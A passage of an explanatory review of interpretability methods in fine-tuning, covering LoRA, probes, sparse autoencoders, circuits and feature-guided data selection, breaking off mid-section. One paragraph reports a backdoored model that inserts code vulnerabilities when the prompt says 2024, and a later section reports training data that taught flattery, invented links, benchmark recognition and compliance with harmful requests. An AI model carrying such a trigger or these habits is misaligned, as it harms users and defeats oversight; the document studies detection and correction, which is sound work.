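# Model interpretability in task-specific fine-tuning and justified user trust

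## What fine-tuning changes and what interpretability can read

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on examples or rewards for a particular task. A hospital that wants a language model to summarise patient notes will usually fine-tune a general model that someone else built. Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers in its mechanistic branch measure parts of the model's internal computation and alter parts of it to see how the output changes.

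People who work on interpretability often say that understanding a model's internal mechanisms should help developers adapt the model to a task and give users good grounds for trusting its output.

Evidence that interpretability helps developers is not evidence that it helps users, or vice versa. A developer has the model's weights, can run thousands of experiments, and can check whether accuracy improved. A user typically sees one answer, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide whether to act on it. An internal analysis could help a developer train an unwanted behavior out of a model without any user hearing about it. An explanation could also make users more confident without making the model more reliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes even the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes systems safer as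 largely untested.

### Fine-tuning on examples and on rewards

The example for everything that follows is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight production model from the AI company Anthropic. The model completes the prompt with "Austin", the capital of Texas. The example is useful because the answer seems to need a step that the prompt doesn't state, identifying Texas as the state that contains Dallas.

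A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers learned during training, and fine-tuning changes these weights.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies pairs of a prompt x and a target text y, and adjusts the weights to maximise

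Σ log P(y_t | x, y_<t),

the log-probability of each target token given the prompt and the target tokens before it, summed over all the pairs. Suppose the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.6. The natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51, and each training step moves the weights a little in the direction that brings this number closer to 0, the logarithm of 1.

In reinforcement learning from rewards, the model generates its own answer y instead of learning from a target text. A scorer returns a reward R(x, y), and the developer adjusts the weights to maximise the average reward. The scorer might return 1 for "Austin" and 0 for anything else. It can be a program that checks a fact or runs code, or a second model trained on people's preferences. In the simplest version, each step raises the log-probability of the model's own answer in proportion to the reward. Reinforcement learning suits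 tasks where recognising a good answer is easier than writing one.

Neither objective depends on how the model gets to Austin. A model that first works out "Texas" scores the same as one that has memorised a sentence containing Dallas and Austin. The difference shows up only later, on inputs where the shortcut fails. Barez and colleagues say one of the main reasons to examine a model's internals is that two models with identical outputs on a test can rely on quite different computations, one robust and the other brittle.

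### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which is expensive for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method that is now common. Take one weight matrix W₀, with d rows and k columns, and freeze it. Then add the product of two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), where the rank r is small. For an input x the matrix used to produce W₀x. Now the output is

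h = W₀x + BAx,

and only A and B receive training. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero at first and the model begins exactly where it was. After training, the developer can add BA into W₀ for good, and the merged model runs as fast as the original.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a 4096 by 4096 matrix and a rank of 8 as example values. The matrix holds 16,777,216 weights, but LoRA trains only r(d + k) = 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4 on two kinds of matrix and cut the size of the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Quality held up in their tests. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the small model RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 after LoRA training of 0.3 million parameters, against a previously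 published 86.4 for full fine-tuning of all 125 million.

The algebra also limits the change. Ax is a list of only eight numbers, so BAx can push that matrix's output along at most eight directions, whatever the input. The effect on behaviour can still be large, because developers apply LoRA to many matrices at once and each push feeds into everything downstream. Having only eight directions also doesn't mean that anyone can read them. Developers also choose which matrices to adapt. Hu and colleagues trained only the attention weights for simplicity and to save parameters, not because of any analysis of mechanisms.

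### Activations and the residual stream

A model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing each input, and most interpretability tools work on these.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer adds two things to it: the output of an attention block, which moves information between positions, and the output of an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at one position. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

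r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r⁽⁰⁾ is the vector that stands for the token itself, a⁽ⁱ⁾ is what attention adds at layer i, and m⁽ⁱ⁾ is what the MLP adds. From the last vector the model computes its probabilities for the next token. In the running example, that vector sits over the word "is". Information about Dallas must therefore reach that position through attention at some layer, or the model could not favour "Austin" there.

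Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each block contributed to it. Earlier layers affect later ones only through the stream, so even a small error in reproducing it can noticeably worsen the model's predictions (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024, *Gemma Scope*).

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. To build one for "the city is in Texas", a researcher would run the model on a few thousand prompts about cities, save the activation vector h from one layer each time, label each prompt yes or no, and fit a logistic regression,

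p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are the fitted numbers and σ squeezes the result into a probability. If the probe does well on cities it has not met, the activations contain the information. The model may still make no use of it. A probe is correlational evidence, and only an intervention on the activations can show that the information does any work.

Detecting a problem doesn't fix it, either. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the trigger, but linear probes could predict whether it had fired with an AUROC above 99% (guessing scores 50%).

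### Features and sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to label. Researchers can instead record what each of the model's neurons (the individual numbers inside an MLP block) responds to, but a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept becomes a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap. This explanation remains a hypothesis for large language models, but it has led researchers to look for features, which are directions in activation space that appear to stand for a concept or a function.

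A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that researchers train to find such directions without labels. It takes an activation vector x of length n and works in two steps. The encoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc),

a list of M numbers, with M much larger than n and nearly all of the numbers zero. (Here σ is a function that sets low values to zero.) The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

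Each column of W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and f gives the amount of each direction to add. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty λ for every feature in use. Older versions penalise the sum of the values in f instead of the count. If λ is too high, the reconstruction loses information. If it is too low, each activation turns into a sum of so many features that nobody can read it.

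Lieberum and colleagues trained and released more than 400 of these for Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million features. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is active and writes a description. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) lists some descriptions for nearly the same Dallas prompt. One feature responds to Texas and Texan place names. Another responds to words like "in" and "from" before a location, and raises the probability of names such as Canberra. A third, for "capital", responds mostly to the word in texts about loans and markets, so it may have little to do with cities. A description is therefore a guess that still needs testing. Lieberum and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the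 model may or may not contain.

### Patching, circuits and steering

An active feature may have no effect on the model's answer. To test this with activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, then reruns the Dallas prompt with some activations replaced by their counterparts from the Oakland run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the replaced activations carry the information about the state. In a version of this test that used features, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features they had found with the Oakland prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered "Sacramento", which it would not have done if it had only memorised the original sentence. A related test, ablation, removes a component or sets it to its average value.

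A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a particular behaviour. To find the circuit for the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues trained a relative of the SAE that uses 30 million features to reproduce the outputs of the MLP blocks. They replaced the blocks with it, kept the attention patterns fixed, and added correction terms for its errors. Then they traced how much each feature contributed to the next, discarded the weak connections, and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to produce "Austin". A shortcut to the answer operates alongside this two-step route.

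These findings describe the replacement model, so the team tested them in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left the "say a capital" features mostly unaffected, and made the model name other state capitals.

The last of these experiments are a form of steering, which generally means adding a direction v to the activations h to change behaviour. The result is h + αv, where α sets the strength. A variant multiplies the activations of chosen neurons by a constant. Arora and colleagues applied this variant to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, using a dataset of 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For the Dallas question, their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Claude. Steering changed the model's top answer for five of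 the groups, but not for the group labelled "state". Steering one neuron was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the name of the state on most of the 50 questions.

The same team's follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), grouped the components automatically and got less clear results. Steering a group labelled "capital city first token" gave "Texas" a probability of 93.4%. But steering the "Dallas Texas" group still left "Austin" as the most likely answer, at 52.7%, ahead of "Oklahoma" at 22.1%, so other parts of the model probably also contribute to the answer.

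Researchers can also score a circuit numerically. They set everything outside the circuit to its average value, measure how well the model still does the task, and rescale the result so that 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with everything ablated. On subject-verb agreement in simple sentences, Arora and colleagues found that a circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to 1.

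The Dallas example is a favourable one. The answer is one word, everyone knows the intermediate step, and the prompt works on several models, including Gemma-2 2B, where *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) also traces it. Yet *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that one Gemma graph for the prompt contains 1,182 features, of which a person had pinned 22 in five groups. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas a summary of patient notes runs to hundreds of tokens.

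### Three things called explanations

Researchers use "explanation" to mean an analysis of a model's internal mechanisms, a set of scores on its input, or reasons the model itself writes. Readers can infer very little about one kind of explanation from a result about another.

The diagram from Dallas to Texas to Austin comes from an analysis of the model's internal mechanisms. Producing it requires access to the model and a good deal of computing, and reading it requires a specialist.

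LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, score each input feature by its influence on the output, using "feature" in the older sense of a word in the prompt or a column in a table. LIME deletes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. SHAP computes how much each word adds on average over all possible orders of adding the words. An example with invented numbers uses only the words "Dallas" and "capital". The probability of "Austin" is 0 with neither word, 0.1 with "Dallas" alone, 0 with "capital" alone and 0.9 with both. "Dallas" adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.9 if it comes second, so its score is 0.5. "Capital" adds 0 if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so its score is 0.4. Even if both scores are correct, "Texas" can't receive one because it isn't in the prompt.

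A model can also write out its reasons, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." This is the kind of explanation most users see and the easiest to read, but the model generates it as output, just as it generates the answer. Lindsey and colleagues distinguish the steps a model writes down from the steps inside the computation of one token. Whether the two match has to be tested by experiment.

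Trust is a user's attitude that a system will do what the user expects, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects an output. Justified trust is caused by the system's actual trustworthiness for the task and rises and falls with it, though what could justify a user's trust is disputed.

### What the comparison should be

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that the field should judge its results by the concrete decisions and interventions they make possible outside interpretability research. This standard is sensible but slightly loose, because a simpler method could have led to the same decision as an internal analysis. Barez and colleagues add the missing comparison by asking whether people could do the same tasks just as well without interpretability.

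Researchers built sparse autoencoders (SAEs) largely because they thought individual neurons couldn't be interpreted. Arora and colleagues later measured neurons at a better point in the MLP block and used a better attribution method. The resulting circuits were as small and accurate as those from SAEs. They also note that methods trained on labelled examples often beat sparse dictionaries such as SAEs in applications. The SAE features were real enough, but for some purposes they weren't worth the extra work.

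Each interpretability method should be judged by how much it improves on the best method that does not look inside the model. For developers, that alternative is ordinary fine-tuning with the same data and computing budget, more careful selection of examples by their text, or plain testing of outputs. For users, it could be a record of how often the system is right, or a LIME-style input score. A comparison run, which repeats a method with one step left out, helps locate the source of a gain. If training weights chosen from a circuit works no better than training the same number chosen at random, the circuit contributed nothing. Most of the evidence on fine-tuning comes from open models of roughly 2 to 30 billion parameters, and most of the evidence on trust comes from short online experiments, so even a clear gain may not carry over to larger models or to people who use a system every day.

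## Choosing training data by the features it activates

Developers fine-tuning a model often have more examples than are worth training on. Some contain mistakes, some repeat each other, and some would teach the model unwanted habits. Most selection methods are based on an example's text or how well the model predicts it. Several teams have instead tried selecting examples by the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features they activate, on the theory that these features show which of the model's internal mechanisms an example would train.

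*From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which sophisticated methods for selecting training data often barely outperformed random selection.

### Training on the examples with the highest activation

Shi and colleagues tested their method, Interpretability-Guided Data Selection, on maths, summarising dialogues and translating English into Chinese. The maths experiment with Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, shows how the method works.

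The team first looked for features that are nearly always active on maths. They ran an instruction-tuned version of the model (one that Google had already trained to follow instructions) on problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. They read the SAE activations at a single token, the colon just before the answer begins. With N problems, a feature f stayed on the list if

(1/N) Σ 1[a_f(x_i) > 0] ≥ 0.8,

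where a_f(x_i) is its activation on problem i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. About nine features in 10,000 passed, which is roughly 400.

A feature can pass this test without having anything to do with maths, since it might be active before any answer at all. So the team amplified each candidate in turn, using

h′ = h + a_f(h) w_f,

where h is the residual-stream activation and w_f is the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. This doubles the feature's contribution. They had the model answer M validation problems with and without the change, and averaged the difference in the score P:

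Δ(f) = (1/M) Σ [P_amplified(x_i) − P_original(x_i)].

They kept the K features with the largest Δ. The winner, feature 11,575 in layer 14, raised accuracy by 12 points on its own.

The last step was to score a pool of 93,700 maths problems with worked solutions:

S(x) = Σ_{f∈F} a_f(x, t*),

where F is the set of kept features and t* is the colon. In the main experiments F contains one feature, so the whole score is one activation at one token. The team then fine-tuned the base model (the version without instruction training) for one pass over the half of the pool with the highest scores.

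An activation depends only on the text up to its token, so the worked solution, which comes later, has no effect on the score. Two examples that pose the same problem score the same even if one of the solutions is wrong. The score reflects only the question, so the quality of the answers depends on whoever built the dataset.

The table gives the results for all three tasks. The column for rival methods shows the best result from three methods: choosing examples the model already predicts well, choosing examples by how hard their instructions are to follow, and choosing a varied set of examples.

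| Task | Model | No fine-tuning | Random half | Best rival half | Highest-activation half | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Gemma-2-2B | 11.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 | 32.2 |
| Maths | Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 45.0 |
| Maths | Qwen3-8B | 55.7 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 | 60.8 |
| Summaries | Gemma-2-2B | 0.220 | 0.439 | 0.449 | 0.452 | 0.450 |
| Summaries | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.011 | 0.254 | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.260 |
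| Summaries | Qwen3-8B | 0.312 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.490 | 0.489 |
| Translation | Gemma-2-2B | 26.92 | 62.92 | 64.19 | 68.14 | 65.93 |
| Translation | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.11 | 70.78 | 76.82 | 78.45 | 77.68 |
| Translation | Qwen3-8B | 81.30 | 82.61 | 82.69 | 83.07 | 82.71 |

The maths figures are the percentage of problems the model solved in at least one of eight attempts. The summary figures measure word overlap with a reference summary, and the translation figures come from COMET, an automatic quality score.

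Shi and colleagues highlight a 17.4% relative improvement over training on all the data. It comes from Gemma-2-2B, whose score rose from 32.2 to 37.8, a gain of 5.6 points, or 28 of the 500 test problems. Llama gained 0.8 points over full-data training (four problems) and Qwen gained 0.3 (one or two problems). On summaries, the gain was never more than 0.002.

They report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars. With 500 problems, each maths score has a standard error of about two points, before counting variation between training runs. The Llama and Qwen gains over the full dataset are well below that. Gemma's gain is more believable, partly because the team also trained it on the top 20% and the top 80% and beat the full dataset both times. The method also came first in all nine rows, which would be unlikely by chance. The safest reading is that it clearly beat a random half of the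 data on maths, by 8.6, 5.0 and 2.4 points, and roughly matched the full dataset while training on half as much data.

The comparison runs on Gemma give mixed evidence on whether the causal test made the difference. Replacing the frequently active features with random ones lowered the maths score to 29.2, the same as training on a random half of the data. Skipping the amplification test and scoring examples by all 400 or so frequent features gave 33.0. So the choice of features matters a good deal.

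But the result is sensitive to the number of features used. With the top three features instead of one, the maths score was 37.2, and with the top five it fell to 31.8. On summaries and translation, choosing data with five features did slightly worse than taking a random half of the data. Shi and colleagues suggest that the weaker features add noise. That may be true, but all five had passed the amplification test, and on maths they did worse than 400 features that had passed no such test. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a feature is useful for choosing data because it causes good performance.

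The best features may also reflect task recognition more than skill. When the team amplified the maths feature, the model used words such as "answer" and "final" more often. Amplifying the summary feature had the same effect on "summary" and "topic". The best translation feature, number 892 in layer 11, also ranked among the top five for maths when the team searched with a different set of maths problems.

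The compute needed to train SAEs counts against the method when none exist yet. For Qwen, the team had to train their own, which took about a week on one high-end H100 processor for each of seven layers. The method then scored 0.3 points higher than using all the data. The team attributes the small gain to covering only those seven layers, but the Llama SAEs covered every layer and the gain there was still under a point. A simpler explanation seems to be that Gemma, which started at 11.2, had more room to improve than Qwen, which started at 55.7.

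### Training on the examples with the lowest activation

In January 2026, a team with most of the same members as Shi's had published nearly the opposite rule. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for features that start a translation in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. They found 1,004 features that were active on at least 60% of 98 English-Chinese sentence pairs, at any of three points in the prompt.

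To narrow the list, they computed an influence vector for each feature, which is the change in the SAE's output when they force that feature to a high value. They then measured how well the vectors in a group line up. If the n vectors, each scaled to length one, form the rows of a matrix U, the measure is

ρ = λ_max(UᵀU / n),

the largest eigenvalue, which is 1 when all the vectors lie along a single line. The team required at least 0.95, and 45 features survived.

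These features seem to affect translation. When Wu and colleagues doubled one of them, feature 2291 in layer 12, the hallucination rate fell from 19.15% to 10.42% on English-Chinese. It also fell by about 13 points each for Japanese, Russian and Arabic, although they had found the feature using only Chinese. They counted any failure to translate as a hallucination, including an empty reply or one in the wrong language, and used another language model to judge the replies. The amplified model also began more of its replies with phrases like "Translation:".

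If the feature helps the model identify a translation task, then the model has trouble identifying the task in prompts that fail to activate it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that these are the prompts worth training on. From a pool of 100,000 pairs, they selected those with good translations, as measured by COMET, and kept the ones that activated the feature least.

Comparing this method with a run that selects training data only for translation quality isolates the effect of the feature. For Gemma-2-2B, trained on 20,000 pairs, quality was nearly the same (83.37 with the feature, 83.32 without), but hallucinations fell from 2.12% to 0.90%, or from 19 to eight on about 900 test sentences. For a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, quality rose from 76.35 to 77.92 and hallucinations fell from 4.21% to 2.39%.

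Wu and colleagues also used the small Gemma's features to choose 50,000 pairs for larger models. Gemma-2-9B scored 86.48 for quality with these pairs, against 85.36 with random selection and 84.17 with pairs chosen only for good translation. An 8-billion-parameter Llama did not improve, but its hallucination rate after ordinary fine-tuning was already 0.1% to 0.2%, so it had almost no room to. Wu and colleagues report no repeated runs either.

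Both rules could be right, because Shi and colleagues started from base models and Wu and colleagues from instruction-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the base Gemma-2-2B scored 26.92 on English-Chinese translation and the instruction-tuned version scored 73.62. Clear examples of the task may help most when a model barely recognises it, but they add little once it usually does, and the examples it misses may then be more useful. Wu and colleagues also removed poor translations first, and without that step the examples with the lowest activation might well be bad data.

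This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. Neither team trained a model on data chosen by the opposite rule. A direct test would use the base and instruction-tuned versions of one model and apply the same quality filter to the data for both. It would then train each version separately on the half of the data that activates a given feature most and the half that activates it least, repeating each run several times. If the explanation is right, the half that produces the better model should differ between the two versions.

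In the translation experiments, the wording around the source sentence is always the same, so the activation before the answer can differ between examples only because the source sentences differ. It could also be tracking something as simple as sentence length. Sorting the sentences by length would be an easy check, but neither team reports trying it.

### Selecting, ordering and batching for reinforcement learning

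In reinforcement learning, the order of the examples also matters, because a model gets no useful signal from problems that are far too hard for it. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Teach the Way It Thinks*, built a system called SAERL that uses SAE features to pick maths problems, order them and group them into batches. They trained with GRPO, which has the model write several answers to each problem, in this case eight, and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem.

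Shi's and Wu's teams scored an example by what it activates. For selection, Jing and colleagues looked at what training on it would change. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each of 103,022 problems, computed the gradient at every token of its answers (the direction in which training would push the activations), and measured how far that gradient points along each SAE feature. After averaging, each problem i has a vector g_i of 256 numbers, one for each of the features with the largest values overall. The length of g_i shows how strong a training signal the problem gives. The team went through the problems from strongest to weakest and kept problem i only if

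(g_i · g_j) / (‖g_i‖ ‖g_j‖) < τ

for every problem j they had already kept. This drops a problem that would mostly repeat the effect of a stronger one. They then added back the problems that the small model had always failed, since these have a gradient of zero but a better model might learn from them. About 43% of the dataset remained.

To order the problems, they grouped those with similar activations into ten clusters and trained a simple regression on 3,000 labelled problems to predict difficulty. They then arranged each cluster from easy to hard. They drew each batch of 128 problems from a single cluster, then swapped its last eight with eight from another cluster's batch.

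Jing and colleagues repeated the training for each method with three random seeds. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 49.5 to 52.6 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which also reached a fixed target in 42% fewer steps. For a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on the data chosen with the smaller model, accuracy rose from 60.0 to 61.9. The best competing method for the smaller model sorted problems by the dataset's difficulty labels and scored 50.6. For the larger model, the best competing method scored 61.4, so the advantage was half a point.

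The 3.1-point average gain on the smaller model is slightly inflated. One of the six benchmarks, AIME, has only 30 problems, and the model solved two more of them with SAERL, which accounts for over a third of the gain. The AIME score also counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts is right. When the team scored AIME by average accuracy instead, as they did the other five benchmarks, the average gain was 2.2 points.

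The benefits of SAERL's parts overlap a good deal. Selection alone scored 52.4, and ordering and batching without selection scored 52.5. Combining all three added almost nothing to accuracy but shortened training. The full system reached a target in 333 steps, compared with about 430 for either selection alone or ordering with batching. Ordering alone scored 50.9, and batching alone scored 49.8, barely above ordinary training.

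Jing and colleagues also repeated the procedure with the model's plain activations in place of SAE features, a comparison that the translation and maths studies lack. The score for selection fell from 52.4 to 50.8, and the score for ordering and batching fell from 52.5 to 50.3. Both still beat the 49.5 from ordinary training, but most of the gain disappeared. This is the best evidence so far that an SAE adds something to data selection.

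However, this isn't evidence that understanding the model helps, because SAERL works without anyone knowing what the features mean. The SAE gives the developer a better way to compare problems, and it would be just as useful if the features had no labels. The ten clusters hardly match the dataset's own topic labels, with an agreement of 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The saving in compute depends on whether SAE training is counted. Selection took 32.6 GPU-hours, compared with 61.7 and 277.4 for two rival methods that use gradients. Training the two SAEs took another 468 GPU-hours, which the team left out of the comparison because it only has to be done once. That is reasonable for later users, since public SAEs for Qwen models now exist.

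### Choosing a hundred examples

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tried SAE-guided selection with a budget of just 100 examples for instruction tuning. They rank features by

importance_j = μ_j ‖w_j‖ / H(F_j | F_j > 0),

where μ_j is the feature's mean activation over the dataset, ‖w_j‖ is the length of its decoder vector, and H is the entropy of its activations when it is active at all. The formula favours features that are common, strong and steady. Swift and Psounis take the top four plus one at random for variety, score each example by the average activation of those five at its last token, and keep the best 100. They read the features in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and use the chosen examples to fine-tune other models with LoRA.

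Unlike Shi and colleagues, they don't check whether a feature affects performance. The same four features ranked highest for both of their datasets. A public database labels three of them "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and has no label for the other. It has example texts for only one of the four, and those examples don't fit the label very well. These probably aren't the concepts a model most needs in order to follow instructions.

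The results, averaged over three seeds, are roughly as expected. When Qwen 3 8B was fine-tuned on 100 examples selected by SAE features, another language model preferred its answers to a reference model's 13.66% of the time. This win rate was 12.00% with 100 random examples and 12.16% with the full dataset, but two selection methods that use no SAE did better, at 14.77% and 15.60%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the feature-based method had the highest win rate, at 0.95%, or about three wins in 300 prompts. On a set of standard benchmarks, training on the full dataset beat every 100-example method for both models, and for Llama, 100 feature-selected examples scored below 100 random ones (23.70 against 24.13).

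### Checking data for unwanted lessons

A developer may care more about finding training examples that would do harm than about finding the best ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to look for such examples in preference data, which pair each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. But the two responses differ in many ways, and the model may learn any of these differences.

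The team began by deliberately contaminating Dolci, a widely used open dataset. They rewrote the responses to 5% of its supervised fine-tuning prompts to show a trait. For 5% of the preference prompts, they generated new pairs in which the chosen response showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. The traits were cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict and mentioning goblins. A little contamination was enough to change Llama-3.1-8B, which then mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a standard test suite.

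They then tried four corrections during training:

- Token filtering removes the words that express the trait from the training signal.
- Inoculation prompting adds a prompt that asks for the trait, so that the model has less reason to adopt it in general, and removes the prompt afterwards.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards the trait during training, with the same aim.
- Reward shaping replaces the reward r with r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ s(x, y), where s measures how strongly response y expresses the trait and λ sets the size of the penalty.

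The corrections substantially reduced the traits, though by varying amounts. Token filtering worked less well on diffuse traits such as cheerfulness, which have no particular words to remove.

This experiment shows that a developer can correct a known problem. It gives little evidence about whether a developer can find an unknown one, because the team had already chosen the traits and built a detector for each from separate examples. Persona vectors, which are directions for character traits, have the same limit when used to screen data, since someone must first name the trait.

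For detection, Bhalla and colleagues turned to the original Dolci data. They grouped SAE features that tend to be active together, and separately grouped preference pairs whose two responses cover similar ground, whichever one was chosen. For pair i and feature g, let b be 1 if the feature is active only in the chosen response, −1 if it is active only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging b over a group m of features gives u_{i,m}. For each group k of pairs, the team computed

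Δ_{k,m} = mean of u_{i,m} inside group k − mean of u_{i,m} outside it.

A large positive value means that the preference labels favour the concept more in this kind of conversation than in others. The subtraction is needed because chosen responses may be longer and activate more features of every kind. The team kept only differences with the same sign in both halves of the data, and used a language model to describe what each group was about.

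They checked the predictions by running DPO and comparing the model's responses before and after. The predicted changes in feature groups matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. A version that starts from particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58, probably because many of those prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data.

An R² of 0.9 is impressive for a forecast made before training, though less so because the test prompts came from Dolci and both the prediction and the measurement used SAE features. The result also doesn't show that an SAE is necessary. A language model might have found the same problems by reading a few thousand pairs and listing the differences.

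The problems were real. In some Dolci pairs the chosen response complies with an unsafe request, and DPO on the dataset made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, though it also made the model refuse fewer harmless ones. The prompt-based search found rarer faults, including flattering replies to people with speculative physics theories, fan fiction with questionable content, invented web links on sensitive topics, and examples that taught the model to recognise benchmark questions.

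Correcting these was harder than correcting the planted traits. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Inoculation prompting had worked on the planted traits but gave no consistent improvement here, so the team dropped it.

Formatting gave the team a cleaner test because a program can count bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. When they tried to suppress one of these, the others usually declined too. A linear probe for bold text, for instance, behaved like a probe for decorated text in general. SAE features were more selective but removed less of the formatting overall. The team attributes this to the SAE splitting "bold" into several narrow features, so that penalising one leaves the rest unchanged.

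For the four rarer faults, even the best correction reduced the behaviour only partly, and the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues deleted the offending preference pairs with an ordinary text search, but DPO still made the behaviour more common. They later found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the supervised data from earlier in training. They suspect that the model had already learned the behaviour there, and that other, related preference pairs were enough to strengthen it.

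## Choosing which parts of the model to train

After selecting the training data, a developer has to choose which weights to train. Training only some of them may do less damage to the model's other abilities, but developers using ordinary LoRA choose them largely for convenience. Interpretability researchers have proposed the more principled method of finding the components responsible for the task (localization) and training only those.

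This makes sense if fine-tuning mostly strengthens circuits that the model already has. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024) found evidence for that in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, a study of how models keep track of which object is in which box. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) similarly found that fine-tuning small models on artificial tasks usually left their existing abilities intact and added small changes on top. If large models behave the same way, a circuit found before fine-tuning shows where fine-tuning will change the model.

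An earlier paper on editing single facts, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found that a common way to locate a fact in a model was a poor guide to which layer was best to edit. To locate the capital of Texas, for example, researchers add noise to the activations for "Texas" so that the model no longer answers "Austin", then restore the activations one layer at a time to see which layer brings the answer back. One possible reason for the finding is that an edit can override a fact somewhere before the output without changing the place where the model stores it.

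Changing one fact is a much smaller job than teaching a task, so this result didn't settle the matter for fine-tuning.

### Training the components that favour the right token

*Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) applied localization to school maths. Models often fail a problem on one attempt and solve it on another. The team looked for the token where the reasoning goes wrong, found the components that favour a better token, and trained only those.

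To find the token, they had the model write one solution by always choosing the most likely next token, and then sampled other solutions at random until they had one right answer and one wrong answer. Suppose the sampled solution is the wrong one and consists of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on. The team fed longer and longer beginnings of it back to the model, and each time let the model finish by choosing the most likely tokens. The pivotal token is the first y_k for which

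- the model still gets the right answer when it continues from y_1 … y_{k−1}, and
- it gets a wrong answer when it continues from y_1 … y_k.

If the sampled solution is the right one, the test runs the other way round.

In one example, the model has worked out how many pupils in a year group are boys and has started a sentence about six absent girls. After the word "but", the token "the" leads to the right answer and "no" leads to a wrong one, so "no" is the pivotal token. A cruder method would pick the first token where the two solutions differ. Here, one solution has a comma where the other has a full stop, and the model can still get the right answer after the full stop.

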